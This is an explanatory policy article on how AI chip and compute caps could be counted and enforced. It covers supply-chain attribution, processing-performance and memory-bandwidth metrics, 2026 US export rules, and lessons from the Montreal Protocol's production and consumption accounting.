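# Measuring and capping AI compute and chip output across producing and consuming countries

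## What a cap on chips or compute would count

A cap on AI chips or compute is a legal limit on the hardware or computing work that goes into artificial intelligence. Compute means computing power. An AI chip is a finished processor package that companies use mainly to train or run AI models in data centers. Proposals to restrain AI often focus on chips because officials can count them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such limits are practical to check because the chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

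Counting one country's chips is hard because a chip may pass through four or five countries between the design office and the first paying customer, and each could plausibly claim or disown it. A limit of one million chips a year means different things depending on whether officials count chips at the factory gate, at customs, in the data center, or by who uses the machines.

### The route of one chip

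The H200, a data-center processor from the American company Nvidia, is a useful example because both the United States and China licensed its movement in 2026. The chip starts as a design, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organization Epoch AI, covers four other major vendors: Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China. Google held more AI computing power than any other owner at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's in-house TPU chips.

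Nvidia owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints its circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which yields many processor dies. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, and probably only two or three plants run the five-nanometer process behind most AI chips. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that TSMC also dominates the newer three-nanometer process. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that draw the finest circuits.

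The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, beside it. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names only these three, but *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes Changxin Memory Technologies as the leader of China's efforts to develop its own HBM.

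Advanced packaging then turns these parts into a chip. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin wiring layer with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck on output in late 2024 and early 2025, and TrendForce found that the shortage persisted in April 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company offers the method at comparable scale or yield. Working AI chips can be counted only after packaging, because the dies and memory are separate until then.

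After testing, a server maker mounts the packages on boards with ordinary processors and networking equipment, and a data center operator installs the servers. The operator may use the computing power itself or rent it to a customer on another continent, who uses it over a network. Such rental is called remote access.

China has a partly separate supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs its own Ascend chips, and the Congressional Research Service cites experts who say Chinese factories made them. Inspectors at every TSMC plant would see most of the world's AI chips, but not those made in Chinese factories.

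### Which country is the producer, and which the consumer

The H200 has an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer and, often, Korean memory. If production is assigned by the designer's nationality, nearly all the world's AI chips are American; if it is assigned by place of packaging, the H200 is Taiwanese. Even when TSMC does both steps, fabricating a wafer in Arizona and packaging the dies in Taiwan, the output is American under a count of wafers but not under a count of finished packages. A production cap, which limits how much a country's factories may make in a period, therefore has to name a single event, such as passing final test, at which a chip is counted.

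Counting consumption raises the same difficulty. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment of H200s before export to China. A chip that TSMC packaged in Taiwan therefore enters the United States as an import and leaves as an export without being used there. It can also be unclear when a chip counts as having arrived in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Those chips would count as American sales to Chinese buyers but not as mainland imports.

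Some chips with Chinese owners may never reach the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issues its own import licenses case by case, and that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. Counting those chips by owner would therefore assign them to a different country than counting them by location.

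Renting further separates where chips are located from who uses them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, while companies headquartered in China rented time in data centers in those countries. Customs figures make Malaysia look like a large consumer of AI hardware, but a good part of the computing went to foreign users. Import statistics cannot show how much.

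### Flow, stock and use

A cap can limit flow, stock or use. Flow is the number of chips a country makes or imports in a period. Stock is the number of working chips in the country on a given date. Use is the computation those chips actually perform.

A country's stock of chips can keep growing even after a cap reduces the number it adds each year. For example, a hypothetical country with one million installed chips that adds 400,000 a year and retires 100,000 would have 1.3 million after a year. If a cap halved the additions to 200,000, the stock would still grow to 1.1 million. The stock would shrink only if the cap were lower than the number of chips retired each year. Even then, the country's total computing power could grow, because new chips are usually more powerful than old ones. Retirement matters here because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to the notes on If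 Anyone Builds It.

Published figures often blur the difference between computing capacity sold and capacity in use. Epoch AI's sales data put cumulative capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. That total adds up years of deliveries, so it matches the capacity in use only if owners have scrapped, broken or shelved very little of what they bought.

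Use brings in time and intensity:

computation performed = installed computing power × share of that power in use × time

A cap on use counts the operations that chips perform, so chips in storage or in a data center without electricity count as zero. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits use directly. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also limits the stock of chips by forbidding concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

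An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them, running at half their peak, need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic, both times halve. An unmonitored cluster of permitted size could therefore break the approval rule in about two weeks, but it would need years to complete a prohibited run. A cluster of 1,600 could complete that run in two weeks. Because inspectors cannot observe use from outside, the limit on use depends on the limit on stock, which they have some chance of checking.

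### Four places to count

The four practical places to count chips are the factory, the border, the data center and the user. The table uses invented figures, in thousands of chips, to follow one year's output in an imaginary world of four countries that starts with no chips installed.

| Country | Factory output | Imports | Installed chips | Chips serving its own companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
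| Has the packaging plants | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the largest AI developers | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Hosts data centers for foreign customers | 0 | 200 | 180 | 30 |
| Has companies that rent computing abroad | 0 | 100 | 100 | 250 |

The count in the bottom row is 0, 100 or 250, depending on where it is taken. In the row above, 20,000 imported chips are in a warehouse at the end of the year, so the import and installation counts differ even though nobody has broken a rule.

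Counting chips at the factory has the advantage that there are few sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that packaging, memory and lithography are concentrated enough to make it feasible to monitor production and, at worst, to halt it. A factory count doesn't show where the chips go afterwards, and it covers only factories whose governments let inspectors in.

Governments can count chips at the border using the customs declarations and export licenses they already have. A border count misses smuggled chips. It also misses chips that stay in the country that made them, so it would be a poor measure of China's total if Huawei's output grows.

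The stock of chips is in data centers, and finding all of these takes a lot of work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Its search for sites covered only the largest facilities, so a determined government would do better. Still, the gap suggests that learning who bought a chip is much easier than learning where it runs. Governments can also compel disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to report their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

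Counting by user comes closest to what most caps are meant to restrain, but it requires the most private information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures to estimate how much computing five developers use, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four largest owners of AI computing, which are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A regulator who wanted firmer numbers would need customer records from the data centers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, each with its own methods.

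### Who wants a cap, and for what

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want to slow frontier development. Their aim is to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers can make it safe. For that purpose the world total matters, and a chip in a friendly country counts as much as one in a hostile country. Capping new output alone would leave every installed chip running, so their draft also calls for locating existing chips and monitoring what they do.

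Washington has mostly pursued a relative aim, to keep China behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, wrote in January 2026 that its conditions on H200-class exports should ensure that the destination's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. One condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. This cap rises whenever Americans buy more, so it limits the ratio of Chinese to American shipments but not the total. It also fits the stated aim only loosely, because capabilities depend on a stock of computing that includes Chinese-made chips and, in effect, computing rented abroad, while the cap limits the flow of particular American products.

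Other proposals rely more on counting chips than on capping them. If inspectors know how many chips exist, they can ask where each one is located, which lets them check compliance with an agreement about the use of AI. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking of chip production and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include production caps. The notes on If Anyone Builds It present a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails, because a ban would lose the ordinary benefits of the hardware. Even a ban would require some inspection to confirm that factories weren't making AI chips.

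### What is in force

Export licenses are the main instrument in use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains a new American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides more than a threshold amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing power, or about 750 H100s. Part of the American count is therefore now based on who uses the computing rather than on which chips cross the border. Exceeding the threshold only triggers the license requirement, and the government may approve larger amounts.

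Import quotas have rarely operated in practice. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on the computing power that companies could sell to most countries, as The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reported. The government never enforced this regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. The 50 percent condition on sales to China comes closer to a working quota, but in November 2026 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

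No binding cap on the production of AI chips is known to be in force anywhere as of late 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss production caps only as proposals, and neither American rule of 2026 limits output, but a cap in some other country's law could have escaped notice. The American rules do restrict whose chips a plant may make or deliver. Exporters of H200-class chips to China must certify that the order will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. Under the November rule, chip fabricators and packagers need a license to transfer certain advanced chips when the designer lacks approved or authorized status. A plant may still make as many chips as its wafers, memory and packaging lines allow.

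## Choosing the unit of account

Counting chips measures computing power only if the chips are alike. By the American measure, the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the power of an H100. The processor in Nvidia's GB300, a server product from 2025, has nearly four times the power of an H100. A quota of 50,000 chips would let in the equivalent of about 7,500 H100s if the importer bought H20s, and about 190,000 if it bought GB300 processors. The importer would buy the strongest chips on sale. Makers would also have reason to put more silicon into each package, as Nvidia already does with the B200, which joins two large dies but counts as one chip.

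The 2025 American quotas limited computing power rather than the number of chips. Officials chose this unit to account for differences between individual chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*.

### Total processing performance

The American unit is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

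TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the work in running a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the rate listed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger input to the multiplication.

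A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip roughly the same score at every precision. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

TPP counts only the rate for dense matrices. Many chips can skip some of the zeros in a sparse matrix, and makers often advertise the faster rate that results. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832.

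The table applies the formula to makers' advertised dense rates, which are rounded. The Rubin figures are those that Nvidia announced in January 2026.

| Chip | Peak dense rate, trillions of operations a second | TPP | H100s by TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.0 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.0 | 4,800 |
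| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 1.3 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 (one processor) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 3.8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 8.8 | 22,000 |

The GB300 gets its high score from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits it performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of only 40,000. A developer who trains models at 8 bits gets the work of about 2.5 H100s from it, but a TPP quota would count it as 3.8. For Rubin, Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion operations a second for running models. If regulators accepted that as a dense rate, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000. An agreement that uses TPP therefore needs someone with the authority to settle each chip's score.

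Exporters add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment to get its total, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations. The next table converts three American limits into numbers of chips.

| Limit | H100s | B200s | GB300 processors | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790 million TPP (former country quota) | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 | 5,600 |
| 26.9 million TPP (former small-order exception) | 1,700 | 750 | 450 | 190 |
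| 12 million TPP (remote-access threshold since November 2026) | 760 | 330 | 200 | 86 |

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives almost the same numbers for the two former limits. Its figures for newer chips differ slightly, partly because it converts from a rounded figure of 50,000 H100s.

### How makers design to a threshold

Nvidia has redesigned chips to fit American limits at least twice. The 2022 export rule combined a limit on processing power with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of their processing power. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models. It dropped the link-speed limit and added a measure called performance density.

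Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters, not counting dies with older, flat transistors. The Bureau used it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, since cutting a chip in half halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged. Under the 2023 thresholds, the strictest controls covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

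The H20 falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 points under the 2,400 threshold. It uses a cut-down version of the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. In effect, Nvidia kept the density down by leaving much of a large die unused.

A quota on total TPP doesn't need the density test for the same purpose, because two half-size chips use up as much of the quota as one full-size chip. But it needs a rule on which chips count. If it covered only chips above the 2023 thresholds, a country could import any number of H20s without using any of its quota, even though about 334,000 of them add up to 790 million TPP. A low cutoff would close this gap but would also cover gaming cards and other ordinary processors, giving customs officers far more to record.

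A maker can also improve a chip without raising its TPP, by adding faster memory, faster links to other chips, or better handling of sparse matrices. It could also lower a chip's TPP with little effect on some buyers. If Nvidia removed the extra 4-bit speed from the GB300, the chip's TPP would fall by a third, but customers who train at 8 bits would be unaffected.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

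TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate but not its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can fetch data from memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a language model can generate text.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, the chip has to read the entire model from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but is faster at this task, with a maximum of about 57 tokens a second.

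The order reverses when the chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the model then produces a token for each of them. The chip needs about two operations per parameter for each user, so with 8-bit parameters calculation becomes the bottleneck at roughly this number of users:

users = peak operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

That works out at 37 users for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. Beyond those numbers of users, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 14,000. The calculation leaves out the stored record of each user's conversation, which the chip also has to read, making bandwidth more important. Still, it shows why no single number ranks these two chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by TPP and 1.2 by bandwidth.

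The January 2026 rule on exports to China uses both measures. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain why it paired the limits, but it probably did so because either one alone would be easy to design around.

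With only a TPP limit, a maker could keep a chip's TPP at 20,900 and give it the 8,000 GB/s memory of a B200. That chip could generate up to 114 tokens a second for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 69 for an H200. The bandwidth limit holds any eligible chip to about 93. If bandwidth were the only limit, a maker could combine H200-class memory with a far higher TPP and sell a much better training chip. Both limits are also just above the specifications of the MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,920 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. This suggests that officials started from products they were willing to license and set the limits to include them.

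The Bureau's definition of bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the package, so moving memory off the package doesn't lower the score. It excludes memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices if that bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. A maker could therefore lower the score by connecting memory through those links, and officials would have to catch this when they review the license.

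Bandwidth would be a poor unit on its own. It would rate an H20 above an H100, although the H100 is far better for training. It would also undercount chips that keep the model in fast memory on the processor die, such as those from the American companies Groq and Cerebras. That memory is not DRAM, so a chip could score close to zero and still run models very quickly.

### Other units

An H100-equivalent is easier to picture than a million TPP, but it has no meaning until someone defines the conversion. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. That limit is four GB300 processors or 106 H20s if converted by TPP, but six GB300 processors or 13 H20s if converted by memory bandwidth. The unit misses whatever the underlying measure misses, and a chipmaker could lower a chip's score in the same way.

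One advantage of counting HBM capacity, measured in gigabytes, is that very few companies make the memory, so inspectors could compare their deliveries with the number of finished chips. But capacity is a poor measure of a chip's speed. The H20 is slower than the H100 but has more memory, 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80. An MI325X has 256 gigabytes, so it would count as 3.2 H100s, although its TPP is only 1.3 times as high. Chipmakers could also lower their count by using another kind of memory. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, an AI processor announced in 2025, uses graphics memory instead of HBM, so it would not count toward an HBM cap at all.

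Wafer area measures the silicon that a factory processes, and it changes more slowly than a chip's computing power. The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H100 but uses about twice the area, so TPP per square millimeter rose by only about 15 or 20 percent. The number of wafers a factory has run is also hard to hide. But area doesn't reflect the quality of the design or how many dies work, and it would count an H20 the same as an H100. If the cap covered only the most advanced manufacturing processes, a maker could move parts of the chip to separate dies made on an older process, as AMD already does with the MI325X. A rule that combined an area cap with the performance density test would push designers in opposite directions, because the cap rewards small dies and the test rewards large ones.

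Measuring electrical power covers every chip, whoever made it, and inspectors can check the figure against a site's grid connection and cooling equipment. But computation per watt varies between chips and keeps improving. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the GB300 processor at up to 1,400, and at those ratings the newer chip delivers nearly twice the TPP per watt. Operators can also raise efficiency without a new chip design. Chips usually do more calculations per watt when they run slower at a lower voltage, so a company under a power cap could buy extra chips and run them all below full speed. Power readings also include cooling and any ordinary computing at the same site.

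The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report a chip's HBM capacity and peak power consumption, but it limits neither.

### What happens to a fixed cap over time

The United States has replaced a computing unit before. Its earlier export rules measured processors in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised one threshold from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS, and four years later the government stopped using the underlying formula for computers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula had not kept up with computer design and treated machines built from cheap, widely sold processors as equal to specialized high-performance systems.

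Even a unit that stays accurate will mean something different after a few years. Under a fixed TPP cap, the number of chips a country may import falls as the chips improve. CSIS takes Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, which gives:

chips allowed after t years = chips allowed today × 2^(−t/1.9)

By this calculation, the 790 million TPP quota, equivalent to about 13,200 GB300 processors, would cover only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. CSIS cautions that future gains could be larger or smaller, and come sooner or later. It concludes that caps which look generous soon become restrictive. However, the country's permitted computing power stays the same, because the 6,400 newer chips could do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s, in less space and with less electricity. Its share of the world total shrinks if uncapped countries keep buying.

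Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap over time, because developers learn to get the same result from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given result halves every year. After 3.8 years, a fixed amount of TPP would achieve as much as about 14 times that amount does today. If the cap were on the number of chips, each chip would also have become four times as powerful, making the combined gain about 56-fold. To hold AI capabilities steady, a cap on TPP would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 14, and a cap on chips by a factor of about 56.

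Part of this effect comes from the TPP formula. An H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits and at 8 bits, but it performs twice as many operations per second at 8. A developer who learns to train at 8 bits without losing quality gets twice as much useful work from each unit of TPP, while the recorded total stays the same.

### Weighting in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also had to add up unlike things. UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty text as the United Nations Environment Programme publishes it, tells each country to multiply its yearly production of each substance by that substance's ozone-depleting potential and then add up the results within each group:

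calculated production = sum of (quantity of each substance × its ozone-depleting potential)

The refrigerant CFC-11 is the reference substance, with an ozone-depleting potential of 1, much as the H100 is the reference for chips. Halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a potential of 10, so one tonne of it counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. A TPP quota uses the same method, but multiplies the number of each chip model by its TPP instead of multiplying tonnes by ozone-depleting potential.

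The comparison is weaker in one respect, because chip makers release new models every year and can design them to score lower under the formula, whereas a molecule of CFC-11 is the same whoever makes it. The treaty could list its weights in an annex and leave them unchanged for years, but a list of chip scores would need regular additions and sometimes a new formula.

The treaty's use of groups may be more useful for chips. Because countries add up each group separately, they can't make more halons by making less CFC-11. The treaty also has a second scale, global warming potential, for hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of the older chemicals and do almost no harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Some older substances have a value on both scales. A chip agreement could likewise give each chip model one score for TPP and another for memory bandwidth, with a separate limit on each.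 If the two were combined into one index, a maker could offset more of one with less of the other.

### Which unit suits which cap

TPP per finished package is the best unit for a production cap, since capping the number of packages would reward makers for building bigger ones. Wafer area and HBM deliveries are useful checks. If a factory's declared output accounts for only half the wafers and memory it received, inspectors have a reason to ask about the rest, although poor yields could explain part of the difference.

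TPP also suits import quotas, provided customs officers have an official list of chip models and their scores, because they can't measure a chip's performance at the border. A separate limit on memory bandwidth makes sense if the quota is meant to restrain running AI models as well as training them. A count of chips is enough when a rule compares shipments of a single product, because every unit has the same TPP. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, describes the 50 percent limit on sales to China in terms of aggregate TPP, but for any one product a count of units gives the same answer.

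TPP provides a common unit for counting installed chips of different generations in one inventory. Expressing the total in H100-equivalents makes it easier to understand if the agreement fixes the conversion. Electricity use can help inspectors find large sites missing from the inventory. For a cap on use, TPP can give only an upper bound on the compute used.

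## Writing the balance of production, imports and exports

Each member of the Montreal Protocol applies the weights described above to its tonnes of each gas and reports two yearly totals, production and consumption, both of which the treaty caps. Members repeatedly clarified what belongs in each total at meetings from 1989 to 2002. Anyone drafting a chip agreement would face most of the same questions, but would need to answer two of them, on equipment and second-hand goods, the opposite way.

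### Production

The treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines production this way:

production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved technologies − amount entirely used as feedstock

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory turns into a different chemical. Recycled and reused material doesn't count as production.

The deductions cover gas that can no longer reach the atmosphere. Without them, a country would use up its limit on material that does no harm. The recycling rule prevents double counting, because the gas in an old refrigerator already counted as production in the year a factory made it. Under the words "approved" and "entirely", a country can't claim credit for a destruction method that the members haven't accepted, or deduct a whole batch when only part of it became another chemical.

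Exported feedstock is harder to deal with because the exporter can't see what the buyer does with it. UNEP's *Decision VII/30* lets the exporting country leave such a shipment out of its accounts. In return, the importer must commit beforehand to using it as feedstock, and the importing country must report the volume to the treaty's secretariat.

The dies and memory stacks that go into a finished chip package are the closest equivalent to feedstock. An agreement that counts packages should leave these parts out of the production total. If a plant in Arizona sends dies to Taiwan for packaging, the rule for exported feedstock could apply almost unchanged. The packaging plant would commit to packaging the dies, and Taiwan would report how many arrived.

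Exemptions by purpose would work poorly for chips, because a chip can be put to another use after it is imported. The treaty doesn't count methyl bromide, a fumigant, when a country uses it for quarantine or to treat goods before shipment. It also exempts feedstock, which is fairly safe because the chemical is used up in making other chemicals. A chip exempted from the quota for use in weather forecasting could be training a language model a month later.

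The rule for used material also has to change. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), imports and exports of used or recycled substances don't count as US consumption. If a chip agreement copied this rule, a country could import any number of second-hand H100s without using any of its quota, even though they calculate as fast as new ones. Used chips should therefore count in full when they cross a border, but not as new production, because moving a chip from an old server to a new one doesn't add a chip to the supply.

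The exclusion caused trouble even for chemicals. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that in 1997 the protocol's members banned exports of used and recycled material by any country still making the same substance after its phase-out date. One aim was to stop sellers from passing off new material as recycled.

### Consumption

The treaty's second total is simpler:

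consumption = production + imports − exports

Countries weight their imports and exports the same way as their production, and the treaty calls the results "calculated levels". For chips, every term in the equation would be measured in H100-equivalents or TPP.

Consumption in this sense is an accounting figure and can differ greatly from use. The American phase-out rule in the Federal Register (1995) defines consumption by the same formula, for newly made bulk chemicals. It lets industry and the public keep using chemicals that companies lawfully made or imported before the deadline. American consumption could therefore be zero in a year when millions of old refrigerators still ran on CFCs.

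A country's calculated consumption could even be negative. The OECD reproduces figures in which American consumption of CFCs and halons fell from 364,000 weighted tons in 1986 to minus 91 in 1994, because using stockpiled material as feedstock can push the figure below zero. A country that sold more old AI chips abroad than it bought in a year would also have negative consumption, even if its accounts were correct.

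All members also need the same accounting year. When the treaty moved the CFC year from July to January, it used a single 18-month transition period with a limit of 150 percent of the annual level. Chip shipments that straddle the new year cause a similar but smaller problem. If a pallet leaves one country on December 30 and reaches another on January 4, the first country records an export in the old year and the second records an import in the new one. The members' combined consumption for the old year is then one pallet too low. Recording both the export and the import under the export date would fix this.

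### Trade with non-members

Since January 1, 1993, member countries have not been able to subtract exports of controlled substances to non-members from their consumption. A member that makes 50 tonnes and exports 10 to a non-member counts as consuming 50 tonnes under the treaty, although only 40 remained in the country. UNEP's copy of the original 1987 text includes the rule, so countries had several years' notice.

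The OECD says the rule against deducting exports to non-members is meant to encourage exporters to persuade their customers to join. The rule also removes the incentive to invent such exports, which would be hard to check. When one member exports to another, the importer's return should show the same shipment. A non-member files no return, so if these exports were deducted, a country could keep 10 tonnes, declare them as exports and lower its consumption on paper.

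The treaty combines this charge with bans. Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990. UNEP's *Article 4* originally banned exports to non-members only for developing countries that had joined. Other members could still export to non-members, but those sales counted against their own allowance. Later amendments extended the export ban to every member, leaving the charge as a backstop.

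The import ban keeps a manufacturer from moving its factory to a non-member and selling the output back to its old customers. The export ban keeps a non-member's industry from using supplies from members to grow. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of certain products containing CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They agreed to discourage exports of production technology and to give no new subsidies for exports of production equipment.

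A chip agreement would need all of these measures. The technology rule would probably have to be a ban, and it would have to cover lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and unpackaged dies. If dies were left out, a non-member could buy them from a member, package them itself and have chips that no member had counted as production. One remedy is to count any die exported to a non-member as a finished chip.

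The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993. According to the OECD, an expert panel had found that tests would in some cases detect no trace of CFCs, and that the cost of testing greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The closest equivalent for chips is an AI model that a non-member has trained and sells abroad. A ban on such models would probably fail for the same reason, because a model's answers don't show which chips trained it.

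Trade with a non-member may continue despite the bans if a meeting of the members finds the country in full compliance and it has submitted its data. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records some of the reasoning behind this exception. A group of negotiators provisionally concluded that world trade rules would permit discrimination against non-members as long as it wasn't arbitrary, and several experts thought there would be no discrimination at all if complying non-members were free to trade. The exception would suit a country that accepts chip inspections but won't sign the agreement for political reasons.

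It is uncertain how much the trade measures achieved. The OECD treats South Korea as perhaps the most important case. Korean output of the controlled chemicals rose from 36 percent of the country's consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics exports, worth $13.5 billion in 1989, faced the threat of restrictions in America and Europe, and it joined the treaty in 1992. It also had other reasons to join, including the prospect of financial aid and a ten-year delay for developing countries. The trade measures were meant to bring every country into the treaty and to keep industry from relocating. Duncan Brack, in a study of the treaty's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

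A chip agreement would have less leverage over a country with its own chip factories and a large home market. China fits that description better than South Korea did in 1990. The agreement's leverage would also depend on which countries had joined, since a ban on trade with non-members would hurt members more if Taiwan, for example, stayed out.

Membership can vary by substance. A country that has joined the treaty but hasn't ratified a later amendment is a non-member for the gases the amendment added. For hydrofluorocarbons, the New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) define a "party" as a party to the 2016 Kigali Amendment. If a chip agreement began with a TPP limit and later added one on memory bandwidth, a country could be a member for the first but not the second. Exporters would need a list of which countries had accepted each limit.

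### Chips inside servers

The treaty counts a chemical in a tank or cylinder but not in a finished product. Under UNEP's *Decision I/12A*, a container is only storage, and its contents count, if someone has to transfer the substance to another container or machine before using it. The contents don't count if the container is part of the equipment that uses the substance. For example, a drum of refrigerant counts at the border, but the refrigerant in a refrigerator doesn't.

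This works tolerably well for gases. The gas in a refrigerator counts as consumption in the country where the factory filled it, so customs officers don't have to work out how many grams each appliance holds. But the appliance may leak its gas years later in another country, whose consumption total doesn't include it.

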